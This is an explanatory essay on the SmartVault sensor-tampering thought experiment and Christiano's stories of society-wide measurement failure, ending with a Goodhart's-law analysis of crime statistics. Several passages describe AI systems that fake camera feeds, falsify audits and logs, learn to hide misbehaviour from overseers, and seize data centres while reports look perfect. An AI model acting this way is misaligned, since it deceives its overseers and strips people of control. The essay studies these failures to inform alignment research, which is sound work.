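# The diamond-vault sensor tampering scenario as a model of measurement failure across a society

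## The SmartVault story

The SmartVault is a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond while the diamond's owner watches through a camera. It comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on alignment theory. In the story, the AI can choose a course of action that leaves the diamond gone while the camera still shows it on its pedestal.

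Governments and voters are often in the same position as the vault's owner. They learn about hospitals, rivers and household incomes mostly from statistics, reports and audits, which can improve while the actual conditions get worse. Christiano has told stories about this happening to a whole society. How well the vault models a society depends on which of its features the argument relies on, and identifying them requires knowing fairly exactly how the vault works.

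### How the vault picks its actions

Christiano and colleagues describe a building full of sensors and actuators (parts that an AI can move or switch). The right combinations of these can stop very sophisticated robberies, but the owner does not know them and can only look at the camera footage. So she trains a model, the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.

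To choose its actions, the vault starts with footage from the camera. A search procedure, the planner, goes through candidate sequences of actions, and the predictor produces a video of the expected result of each. An evaluator, a human in the story, judges whether each video looks good, and the planner carries out the sequence with the best-looking one. A further model can learn to imitate the human judgments, so that a person need not watch every predicted video. For simplicity, the story also assumes that the planner tries options by brute force and that the vault performs all its actions before anyone looks at the outcome.

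In symbols, write $o$ for the footage so far, $a$ for a sequence of actions, $P(o,a)$ for the predicted video and $J$ for the evaluator's score. The vault carries out

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, J(P(o,a)).$$

This design is attractive because people can judge a plan's result without understanding the plan. Many useful sequences of actions would be far too complicated for the owner to follow, but she can easily see whether there is a diamond on the pedestal.

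### How a faked picture can win

That formula does not include the diamond. $J$ scores a video, so two plans with the same predicted video get the same score, even if one locks the robber out and the other lets him leave with the diamond and puts a picture in front of the lens. In a simpler version from the blog Astral Codex Ten, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera, and the human observer, who sees a safe diamond, rates the outcome as good. The AI in that version learns from rewards over millions of simulated thefts, while the original has a planner that searches over forecasts, but in both, the camera can show a safe diamond when the real one has been stolen.

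The fake can also score higher than an honest defense. Suppose the predictor gives an honest defense a 95% chance of producing a video in which the diamond stays put, because some robbers are very good, and gives the taped photo 99%. The planner then picks the photo, even if it has no motive to deceive anyone. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that the danger arises if tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the real goal. If guarding the diamond is easier, the same search may well find a plan that guards it. The story therefore shows that a good score doesn't rule out tampering, but how often tampering wins is an empirical question.

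*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) shows the gap in code. The vault is a list of objects in a small program, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code on it. The diamond is safe if and only if a diamond object is still in the list after both have finished. Instead of reading the list directly, the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the parts of the program that supply the other two readings. All three measurements are positive, though the vault has no diamond. In another example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, the robber takes the glass, and the diamond stays, so all three measurements are correctly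 positive.

The presence of the diamond can be called the true condition, meaning the state of the world that people care about rather than any record of it. The camera picture or hardness reading is an indicator (or proxy), a measurable quantity that people use in place of the true condition. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s with monetary policy in mind, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The picture reliably indicates whether the diamond is there as long as nothing selects actions for their effect on the picture, but the planner's whole job is to select actions that way.

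Christiano and colleagues nevertheless list "thinking about Goodharting" among the things their work leaves out. They ask whether one can get the truth out of the model that made the forecast, rather than how hard one can safely optimize an indicator.

### What the predictor must have worked out

There is hope of getting the truth from the model because it has to track tampering somewhere in its computation to predict the camera's picture correctly. Once a robber has put a screen in front of the lens, the camera shows the screen instead of the room. A model that left the screen out of its calculation would wrongly predict an empty pedestal after the theft, when the camera still shows a diamond.

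"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates this with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it. Some of the predictor's variables might represent large facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others tiny ones, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and for the actions, then computes the probabilities of all the rest, including those for the coming video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will interfere with the camera, some of the variables between these inputs and the predicted video must represent the interference.

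The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the difference by what keeps the picture steady. Normally the picture is steady from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture is just as steady, but now because he noted what the diamond looked like and made the replica to match.

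The predictor "knows" about the theft in this sense. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" keeps the quotation marks, does not formally define knowledge, and does not claim that the model is aware of anything. The Alignment Research Center has since described possible cases in which a predictor would not separate the two causes.

### Asking for the answer, and two ways of giving it

If the information is somewhere in the model, the natural remedy is to ask for it. Christiano and colleagues propose a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter gave the predictor's own conclusion, an evaluator could reject every plan that got a "no" without understanding how the tampering worked. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is their name for the problem of getting a model to report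 facts that it has worked out but that its sensors do not show.

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. People know the answers only for plans they understand, so they train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, a person can follow everything from the video and the list of actions, and any attempt at tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully in hard cases, when they do not understand the plan.

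But two quite different reporters pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every position in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching description. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

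| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond still there?" | Human simulator: same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe (training case) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view (training case) | Theft | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters answer differently only in the last case, which by construction cannot be in the training data, because a person labeling it would write "yes". They give the same answers on everything that people can check, so they get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training should find one and not the other. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, which copies a person's mistakes and scores better for it. Christiano and colleagues set that complication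 aside to show that even perfect labels are not enough. If training produces the human simulator, plans that fool people will still get approved.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example of how oddly a human simulator behaves. A robber repeatedly tries to raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the safe diamond. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Hardly anything about the theft has changed, and the direct translator gives the same answer as before when asked whether the diamond is safe, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes".

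Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity so that training favors the direct translator over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. They argue that this may fail because translation gets more complicated as the predictor gets larger. If the predictor works in terms of atoms or fields, just finding "the diamond" in it may take more machinery than imitating a person. They also consider having a trusted human run the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results using inside knowledge. This catches a simulator of a naive observer, but not a simulator of a very thorough one who checks for every trick a human operator could think of and still misses the tricks that no human would think of.

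The prize contest, held early in 2022, drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to 32 of them and described counterexamples to the main families of proposals. The center rejects a training method as soon as it can describe one possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method fails, so the counterexamples do not mean that the methods would fail in practice.

### Why the authors do not rely on more cameras

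Most people first think of installing more cameras, perhaps pointing at one another. Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are a good precaution, but give two reasons not to rely on them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* warns that extra sensors may stop working as a safeguard once the AI system is sophisticated enough and its plans complex enough. Whether they work depends on the particular sensors and AI, and the paper seeks a method that holds up in the worst case. It counts a human inspector who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* adds that hidden sensors may not help either. An AI could look for them and tamper with those it finds, and a human simulator could predict their readings too and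 give the answer a person would reach from all the readings.

The other reason is that an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system is in an "unnecessarily dangerous and unstable situation", as "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" puts it. The system keeps searching for plans that get past the sensors, and its answers leave out what it has worked out about those plans. The Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms adds that if people improve their measurements step by step, the system may work well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

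The same post also gives two points on the other side. In the modern world, a human rebellion would find it hard to succeed without leaving a trace, and overseers could be very conservative and reject any plan whose record looks at all odd. I read the two earlier reasons as an argument against *depending* on more cameras when the opponent may be far more capable than the people watching. They apply much less to a ministry that wonders whether a second survey would catch a cheating district office, because a safeguard that tends to work is still worth having there.

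### What the story takes for granted

The authors call the vault a simplified caricature, and several of the simplifications matter as soon as one puts a society in its place.

The SmartVault has one predictor, which contains everything anyone could want to know about the theft, and one planner, which sets all the actuators to maximize a single score. But "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mentions in passing that the vault's AI might coordinate with other AI systems.

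The story also has one evaluator. For much of its argument, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that all humans share the same Bayes net, so everyone who watches the video understands it the same way. Nobody in the story has a stake in the picture looking good or keeps quiet after seeing a fake.

The camera works properly until someone tampers with it. In the Alignment Research Center's later version, which has several cameras, there is an explicit assumption that whenever the diamond appears to be in the vault in the starting data, it really is there. The owner therefore starts with accurate pictures, and tampering is a departure from that starting point.

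Finally, the diamond is either in the vault or not, and everyone agrees on what that means. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses such cases on purpose, so that nobody can dispute whether a failure occurred. It treats a quick swap of the diamond for a fake as a central example of undetectable robbery, and sets aside non-central ones, such as replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

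## The same story told about a whole society

Paul Christiano published two stories about measurement failing across a whole society, in March 2019 and April 2021, before he and his colleagues described the vault in December 2021. In both, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pick whatever makes the results look good, and the results keep looking good after people have lost control of events. The 2019 text is mostly argument, with a few short examples. The 2021 text follows one imagined world from an economic boom to its end, and it is much closer to the vault scenario because it includes cameras, auditors and falsified communications.

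### Getting what one can measure

Christiano posted *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The usual picture of an AI catastrophe has a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thinks that failure will probably look different. Part I of the post describes a slow catastrophe, in which machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while the goals they actually care about fall behind. (Part II is about AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and about the sudden breakdown they might cause.)

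He starts with an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behavior and search for actions that would lead him to vote for her. But trial and error can't teach someone how to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether the help was good, so the helper has to understand why the advice is good.

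Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows |
| Higher reported life satisfaction | A good life |
| Fewer reported crimes | Fewer crimes |
| More wealth on paper | More real control over resources |

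The two goals in the same row can both be met for a long time. A police force that prevents burglaries will also record fewer of them. But it can record fewer by discouraging victims from reporting them, and a search based only on the number of reports does not favor prevention over discouraging reports.

Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it lets people try a huge number of strategies. People can still steer events by thinking and talking about the future they want. In his story, that kind of reasoning grows steadily weaker relative to reasoning sharpened by trial and error, until measurable goals determine where society goes.

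He then follows four groups. Companies deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, but eventually make most of their profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors own shares in these companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, but eventually do so by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators may pass laws because the laws seem to address real problems, but eventually the laws achieve this appearance by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". The companies' profits are real money, so only some of these cases involve a false reading like the one produced by taping a photo over a lens.

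For a while, people notice when an indicator has become unreliable, and they can repair the damage by improving it and banning particular abuses. As the system gets more complex, the repairs become too hard for people to work out by reasoning, so they use trial and error for those as well. The repairs then also aim at something measurable, though perhaps over a longer period. *What failure looks like* says that large attempts at reform eventually meet resistance from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

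Society may never reach a point where everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people vaguely sense the problem and support populist reforms, but the reforms are badly aimed. Intellectuals are unsure, partly because people really are getting richer for a while, and partly because the early stages look a lot like corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Even the appearance of prosperity is one of the measurable goals the system pursues. Humans eventually lose any real ability to influence the course of their society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

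Christiano had a similar setup in mind, although the post has no vault and no planner with a single score. In the comments, where he writes as paulfchristiano (2019), he said that people could probably build AI systems that avoid killing anyone by having them "do things that are predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable", which is nearly the SmartVault's design. He added that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, but he told the commenter Carl Shulman that he expected literal tampering with sensors to come late.

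### An imagined world that runs on results

Christiano's April 2021 story describes a failure of outer alignment, in which people train an AI system toward a goal that differs from what they want. It begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, help write code, and invest in companies based on complicated forecasts and machine-made audits. Defense contractors use them to design drones. Things move quickly, but people still understand roughly what is happening, and many are making a lot of money. The American defense establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, and its top priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China.

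Then the details become too hard to follow. Engineers can no longer train a system to produce factory designs that look good to a human, because no human understands what the robots are doing or why one design is better than another. Arguments about investments depend on strange claims about where the economy will be in six months. So people judge by results. They can see that Amazon pays its shareholders, that customers like the products, that the numbers in their accounts go up, and that American cities stay safe in elaborate war games. The vault's owner does the same when she judges a plan by the video because she can't follow the plan itself.

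In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explained why he expects this step. The less time people have to understand a field, the more they will train AI systems by carrying out a proposed action, measuring what happens and rewarding the results they like. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, since most people today don't know what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse and trust that somebody had reasons for it.

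Judging by results first fails in small ways. The narrator's AI financial adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with the money of later ones, and he finds out when he tries to withdraw it. Regulators eventually close the fund, but people with bad advisers lose a lot. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent fourth quarter with no actual revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything there seem fine. The false messages hide the loss of the city just as a photo over the camera lens hides the theft of the diamond. Christiano added in the discussion below the story that the systems behind the Ponzi scheme and the false report understand that customers will be unhappy once they find out, and go ahead anyway.

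These problems are easy to fix. If a fraud comes to light, the owner of the AI system responsible gives it a large penalty. If someone later corrects an audit, people train the systems on the corrected figures. The army checks satellite pictures as well as the messages from the city. The AI systems learn to treat a bank balance or a first report only as a useful sign of the real goal. But the goal they learn includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year.

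In the 2023 talk, Christiano imagined a system that misbehaves and disables a server, and then gets a low reward from a person. Training might then produce a system that stops misbehaving, or one that makes sure no human ever flags the misbehavior. Both would avoid the penalty, and he finds it very unclear which one training would produce. The same difficulty arises with the direct translator and the human simulator, which also behave alike wherever people can check.

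He also listed ways a system could get an undeserved reward, each defeating a more thorough check than the last. A system might flatter the person who judges it, write code that makes simple tests misbehave, falsify the logs that record errors, or replace the program that people use to log in to a machine and inspect it. Christiano doesn't expect systems to progress steadily from small tricks to large ones, because any trick that people catch and punish is a mistake for a system that wants reward. If he is right, people can learn very little from a fall in detected frauds, since it would happen whichever lesson the systems had learned.

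In the story, people respond by making their measurements more and more robust. They audit the auditors, and if someone threatens an auditor, the camera in the auditor's office or the recorded email traffic will show it. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can see it. AI systems forecast the readings of huge numbers of sensors so that people notice anything odd. In the early years this works well, because people still understand what is going on in the world behind the sensors, and something bad is unlikely to happen without causing a report.

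It even solves serious problems. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort in ways that are hard to trace to any person, and every city needs automated defenses. New regulations and surveillance then make attacks traceable, so someone is always liable for the damage. Nobody really understands how these rules work, but people can tell they are safe. Treaties between states also seem to work, and the evidence is that no one is dying. People are healthier and happier "in every way they can measure".

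Many people are still frightened. They could shut the new factories down while experts find out what is going on, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, as AI systems can accurately forecast. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives decide how to delegate to AI systems and get their talking points from AI assistants. Academics study the new machines and treaties much as biologists study an organism they have little hope of understanding.

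People lose control of the measuring equipment in the same way. Machines build and install the sensors and build the network that carries the readings. People can only find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons by asking another AI system, which was ultimately rewarded in training for making sure nothing ever causes trouble.

For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, people can no longer distinguish true warnings from bogus ones. A watchdog trained to look for frightening stories can always find one, and people grow numb to them. When people investigate a claim, some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem that they say they can't demonstrate in a way a human would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible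 robots and components, and can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

Up to this point nothing terrible has happened, because people reject any plan whose forecast shows a catastrophe. But they could still approve a plan that leads to disaster if the forecast shows good news on every camera afterward.

At the end of the story, the systems for detecting problems fail completely, and no report shows it. The records look ideal, but the humans are dead or powerless. Machines put security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications, and destroy other sensors too fast for anyone to easily notice. They seize data centers and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene.

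Experts who think about the failure are not very surprised, because there was no single event they could have prevented had they known about it. They had no method for building better sensors. They could use existing sensors to design new ones, but only by optimizing something they could already measure. Real progress came from people who anticipated a problem by thinking about it or who recognized a true warning, and this was far too slow to keep up with the automated world.

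The AI systems don't need to conspire in the early stages of the story. Christiano explained in the discussion that he imagines them competing all the time rather than acting as one team. Most of this competition is ordinary, as when the marketing systems of two burger chains compete for customers. But every system is misaligned, because it looks for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight.

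### How likely Christiano finds it

Christiano presents the 2021 story as informal and as one of a long series of attempts. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. If the three were independent, a world at least this extreme in all three would have a probability between 0.1% and 0.8%. They are not independent, since a harder alignment problem, for instance, makes a bad outcome more likely. That range is not Christiano's own estimate, but he clearly isn't offering the story as a forecast.

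Christiano also doubts that society would be so competent and unified. He thinks another kind of story is likely, in which everything becomes a mess much earlier, with people yelling at each other and AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere until the means of correcting them collapse. One of the least realistic parts of the story, in his view, is that every AI system keeps trying to make things look good to people. A system might instead care only about the rewards entered into its own training data, and would then need to seize only the computers it runs on. Or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well until it had enough power. He expects these kinds of failures to come somewhat earlier and to look different.

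These two doubts matter a great deal for the comparison with the vault. The story resembles the vault because the reports stay good until the very end. They stay good because society is competent enough to suppress every visible failure and the AI systems care about how things look. In the messier world he suspects is more likely, many people would know that something was wrong.

Christiano guesses that the transition from a "kind of weird" world to extremely rapid change will take between 3 and 30 years, and he centers the story on 3. He finds a much slower version significantly less frightening, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems. The story leaves out the large effort that people would put into alignment with help from AI systems. In the 2019 comments, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

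On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure covers misalignment in general and takes into account the chance that people succeed. If he knew that alignment would fail as badly as it could, he would put the loss close to 100%. In the 2023 talk, he described a related scenario in which AI systems deployed throughout the economy fail together, and he called it the most likely route to catastrophe. But he also said it was "very plausible" that the evidence would show his argument to be "just crazy talk", and he expected clear experimental evidence before a catastrophe if the problems were real.

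### Which part of the vault is which

Christiano never matches the vault to a society part by part, but he does draw some of the parallels. He and his colleagues open their account of the vault with cameras that show "happy humans" whatever is really happening, so people's welfare takes the place of the diamond from the start. In a note to a later discussion of AI systems that act for one person, they add that the reasoning applies almost unchanged to a system acting for a firm, a bureaucracy or a neighborhood. Christiano makes a similar remark about planning in *What failure looks like*, where he writes that the danger of influence-seeking exists whether the reasoning happens inside a single computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents.

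In his stories, though, AI systems do nearly all the forecasting and planning. The second column of the table below comes from his texts, but matching its entries to the vault's parts is an inference. The third column extends the comparison to institutions that people run today and is entirely inference.

| Part of the vault | In Christiano's stories | In today's institutions | Where the match is weakest |
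|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | People's welfare, safety and control over their future | Whether patients recover, rivers are clean and households can pay their bills | The diamond is there or it isn't, while these conditions come in degrees and people disagree about how to weigh them |
| Camera | Account balances, audits, war-game results, cameras and satellites | Official statistics, company reports, audits and inspections | Many separate bodies keep the records, and some records were never accurate |
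| Predictor | AI systems that forecast what sensors and reports will show | Staff and experts who foresee how a decision will affect the published figures | No person or office holds all the information that the vault's predictor contains |
| Planner | Many AI systems, each looking for actions with good-looking results | Managers, officials and politicians who choose what improves their own numbers | They have different goals and often compete, so there is no single score |
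| Evaluator | Investors, customers and the public, who increasingly rely on AI auditors | Voters, ministers, investors and regulators | They see different evidence, and some of them gain from good figures |
| Reporter | AI watchdogs and auditors that people question about dangers | Inspectors, auditors and employees who answer questions about what happened | The vault's reporter can use the predictor's own computation, while an inspector needs evidence or a willing witness |

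The analogy is weakest for the predictor and the reporter. Even Christiano's watchdogs lack the reporter's access to the predictor's computation, because they are separate systems trained to reassure or alarm people. In a ministry, one clerk may know that a figure is false, another may know why somebody wanted it changed, and the economist who forecasts next year's figure may know neither.

Citizens also differ from the diamond's owner because they experience the conditions being measured, while the owner only watches the vault. If a hospital falsifies its waiting times, its patients still wait. Similarly, the citizens coerced by the police force in the 2019 post know what has happened to them, whatever the figures show. In the 2021 story, however, personal experience gives people almost no warning, because for most of the story their lives really do improve, with new homes, good products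 and better health. Meanwhile, they lose the ability to understand and control the systems that keep them safe, which can happen without their feeling any worse off.

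## Poor indicators and corrupted measurements

The SmartVault's camera shows the room accurately until someone tampers with it, but many social statistics leave out part of what matters even when everybody records them honestly. For example, a count of burglaries excludes online fraud, however carefully the police keep it. This is probably the largest difference between the vault and a society, because a society can get misleadingly good news without anyone faking anything.

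A poor indicator is a quantity that people record correctly but that omits part of what they care about. A corrupted measurement is a record that no longer reflects the quantity it is supposed to record, because someone or something interfered. Christiano and colleagues had both in mind. They mention AI systems that tamper with cameras, then add that, more generally, some futures "look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad". The theft in their story, however, is a case of tampering.

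### Where the chain breaks

People who judge conditions by a statistic rely on a chain with three links:

$$\text{true condition} \rightarrow \text{indicator} \rightarrow \text{record} \rightarrow \text{judgment}$$

In a city that worries about crime, the true condition is how safe the residents and their property are. The indicator is the number of burglaries, the record is the number in the police force's annual report, and the judgment is a voter's opinion that the city has become safer or more dangerous.

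Measurement can fail because a poor indicator doesn't track the true condition, or because corruption makes the record differ from the indicator. People can also misinterpret an accurate record. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines legislation that eventually comes with "increasingly convincing narratives about where the world is going", and someone who believes such a narrative might draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures.

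To find out which link has failed, one can imagine the voter seeing the indicator's exact value instead of the record. If that would change the voter's judgment, the record was at fault. If the judgment would stay the same and still be wrong, the problem is the choice of indicator or how the voter interprets it. In the vault, the choice of indicator hardly matters, because the owner only wants the diamond to be there and an accurate picture shows whether it is.

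### One figure, three different years

Suppose the city has 1,000 burglaries in a year, victims report 60% of them, and the police record all 600 reports. The record misses 400 burglaries, but it is still useful for judging change as long as victims keep reporting 60%. The next year, the police record 440 burglaries, a fall of 27%. Three different situations could produce that figure.

| | Burglaries | Share that victims report | Reports | Police record | What else happened |
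|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud year | 733 | 60% | 440 | 440 | Online fraud, which the figure leaves out, rose by 1,000 cases |
| Silent year | 1,100 | 40% | 440 | 440 | Discouraged victims stopped going to the police |
| Reclassification year | 1,100 | 60% | 660 | 440 | Police filed a third of the reports under other offenses |

In the fraud year, the record correctly shows that burglaries fell by about 267, but there were also 1,000 more online frauds. The city is better off on balance if one burglary does more than 3.75 times as much harm as one fraud, and worse off if it does less. An auditor can't settle this by checking the police files, because people have to decide how to weigh the harm of one crime against the other.

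The reclassification year is a plain case of corrupted measurement. Victims made 660 reports, and officers put 220 of them in the wrong category.

The silent year is harder to classify. The record is a perfect count of reports but a very poor guide to burglaries. If officers kept victims waiting for hours or told them that nobody would investigate, they interfered with the measurement before there was a form to falsify. The police in Christiano's 2019 post, who suppress complaints, do the same. But victims might also stop reporting because insurers no longer ask for a police report. In that case nobody has interfered, and the number of reports has just become a worse indicator of burglaries.

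A real case from colonial Hanoi also falls between the two kinds. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells how French officials who feared the plague began paying for dead rats in the spring of 1902. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered every resident one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands, but soon people saw rats without tails in the city, and some residents were breeding rats to harvest the tails. When the program ended, people freed the now worthless rats, and the rat population surged. The officials may have counted the tails accurately, but the tails no longer stood for dead rats because the reward had changed how people obtained them.

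### What a second record would expose

The natural way to check a suspicious figure is to compare it with another record of the same events. According to the Alignment Research Center, some proposals for the vault rely on a similar hope that other sensors or experiments might reveal tampering with one sensor. The city can ask a sample of households whether they were burgled and whether they reported it, and it can count the emergency calls about burglaries. To keep the numbers simple, suppose every report starts with one such call.

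| | Police record | Emergency calls | Victim survey, scaled up to the whole city | Which check exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud year | 440 | 440 | 733 burglaries, 440 of them reported | Neither, unless the survey also asks about fraud |
| Silent year | 440 | 440 | 1,100 burglaries, 440 of them reported | The survey |
| Reclassification year | 440 | 660 | 1,100 burglaries, 660 of them reported | Both |

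The call log reveals nothing in the silent year because the victims who didn't report also didn't call. It only covers what happens after a victim contacts the police. The survey covers the burglary itself, so it can also detect missing reports. In the fraud year, all three records agree and are correct. More records of burglaries would agree too, so the city could keep adding them without ever learning about the fraud.

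A survey is less precise than the table suggests. Suppose the city has 50,000 households, no household is burgled twice, and the survey reaches 2,000 households at random. It would find about 44 victims, give or take 7, if there were 1,100 burglaries in the city, and about 29, give or take 5, if there were 733. The survey would usually cast doubt on the claimed fall in burglaries, but it couldn't establish a rise from 1,000 to 1,100, which would add only about four households to the victims in the sample. The call log isn't a sample, so if it is complete, the gap between 660 calls and 440 recorded burglaries is hard to explain away.

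Methods for detecting tampering in AI systems have the same blind spot. The Alignment Research Center suggests finding the normal reason the camera shows a diamond in data without tampering, then testing whether that reason also explains each new picture. If the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, the center thinks one could plausibly define the robber's action as "not stealing the diamond". In the city, the normal reason for a low burglary figure is that there were few burglaries. The reclassification year would fail this test because its figure is low for another reason, but the fraud year would pass because burglaries did fall.

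*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* likewise assumes that overseers have a set of trusted cases, in which they understand the actions and their effects well enough to avoid tampering. The city could treat its earlier burglary figures as trusted cases and learn from them what an honest record looks like. But those figures never included fraud, so the city could not learn from them that fraud was missing.

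### How pressure on a figure spoils it

All three years could happen without anyone trying to improve the figure. Fraud might rise because more people shop online, and a new computer system might file reports in the wrong category. Goodhart's law applies when someone does try to improve the figure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can only act on a metric $M$, and accepts only states of the world where $M$ reaches some threshold. The paper distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect.

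The regressional type requires only noise. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, selecting for high $M$ also selects for positive noise. Suppose a city ranks its police districts by a score that is the sum of true performance and luck, both normally distributed and equally variable. Districts that score 4 points above average will then have a true performance only 2 points above average, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. The best-scoring district can still be a good choice, but its score overstates its performance.

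In the extremal type, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes a simple rule that people fitted to ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. At other times the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that, although nobody has tampered with it, reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for.

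The causal type arises when the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal, as when someone uses wind-speed data to place so many windmills that they slow the wind. The regulator can intervene in three ways. The first is to act on a shared cause, for instance by training students in general test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests correlate less than before. The second is to act on something that lies between the goal and the metric. The third, which the paper calls metric manipulation, is to set the metric directly, as a teacher does by changing the grades.

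The adversarial type involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant relate one version to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures". In their model, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is irrelevant to it. The other party sees this and selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A is its own goal. Among the cases the regulator then picks, a high $X$ tends to go with what the other party wants. Suppose the city promotes commanders whose districts record few burglaries, and low figures come partly from skill and partly from careless paperwork. A faction in the force could put forward candidates who are both loyal to it and careless with paperwork, and the city would then tend to promote the faction's people.

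Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator offers a reward. The person who wants the reward can use any of the causal forms, including metric manipulation. The term comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

This classification helps show how the burglary years differ. If the city rewards its police for low figures, discouraging victims from reporting is an intervention between goal and metric, and filing reports in the wrong category is metric manipulation. Both are possible in the vault, since a robber can put a photo in front of the lens or replace the video file. The fraud year matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the goal depends on something the metric doesn't reflect. They treat this as a mistake about how the world works, which worsens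 the regressional and extremal effects, rather than as a causal Goodhart effect.

Crime figures can go wrong even when nobody deliberately discourages victims or misfiles reports. John and colleagues argue that selecting on an imperfect proxy is enough to make it diverge from the goal. A city that keeps promoting the commanders with the lowest figures will fill its top ranks with people whose districts happen to undercount, even if none of them knows it. John and colleagues add that the divergence is often partial and appears only where nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure. A regular victim survey could provide that counterbalance in the silent year.

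### When leaving something out does harm

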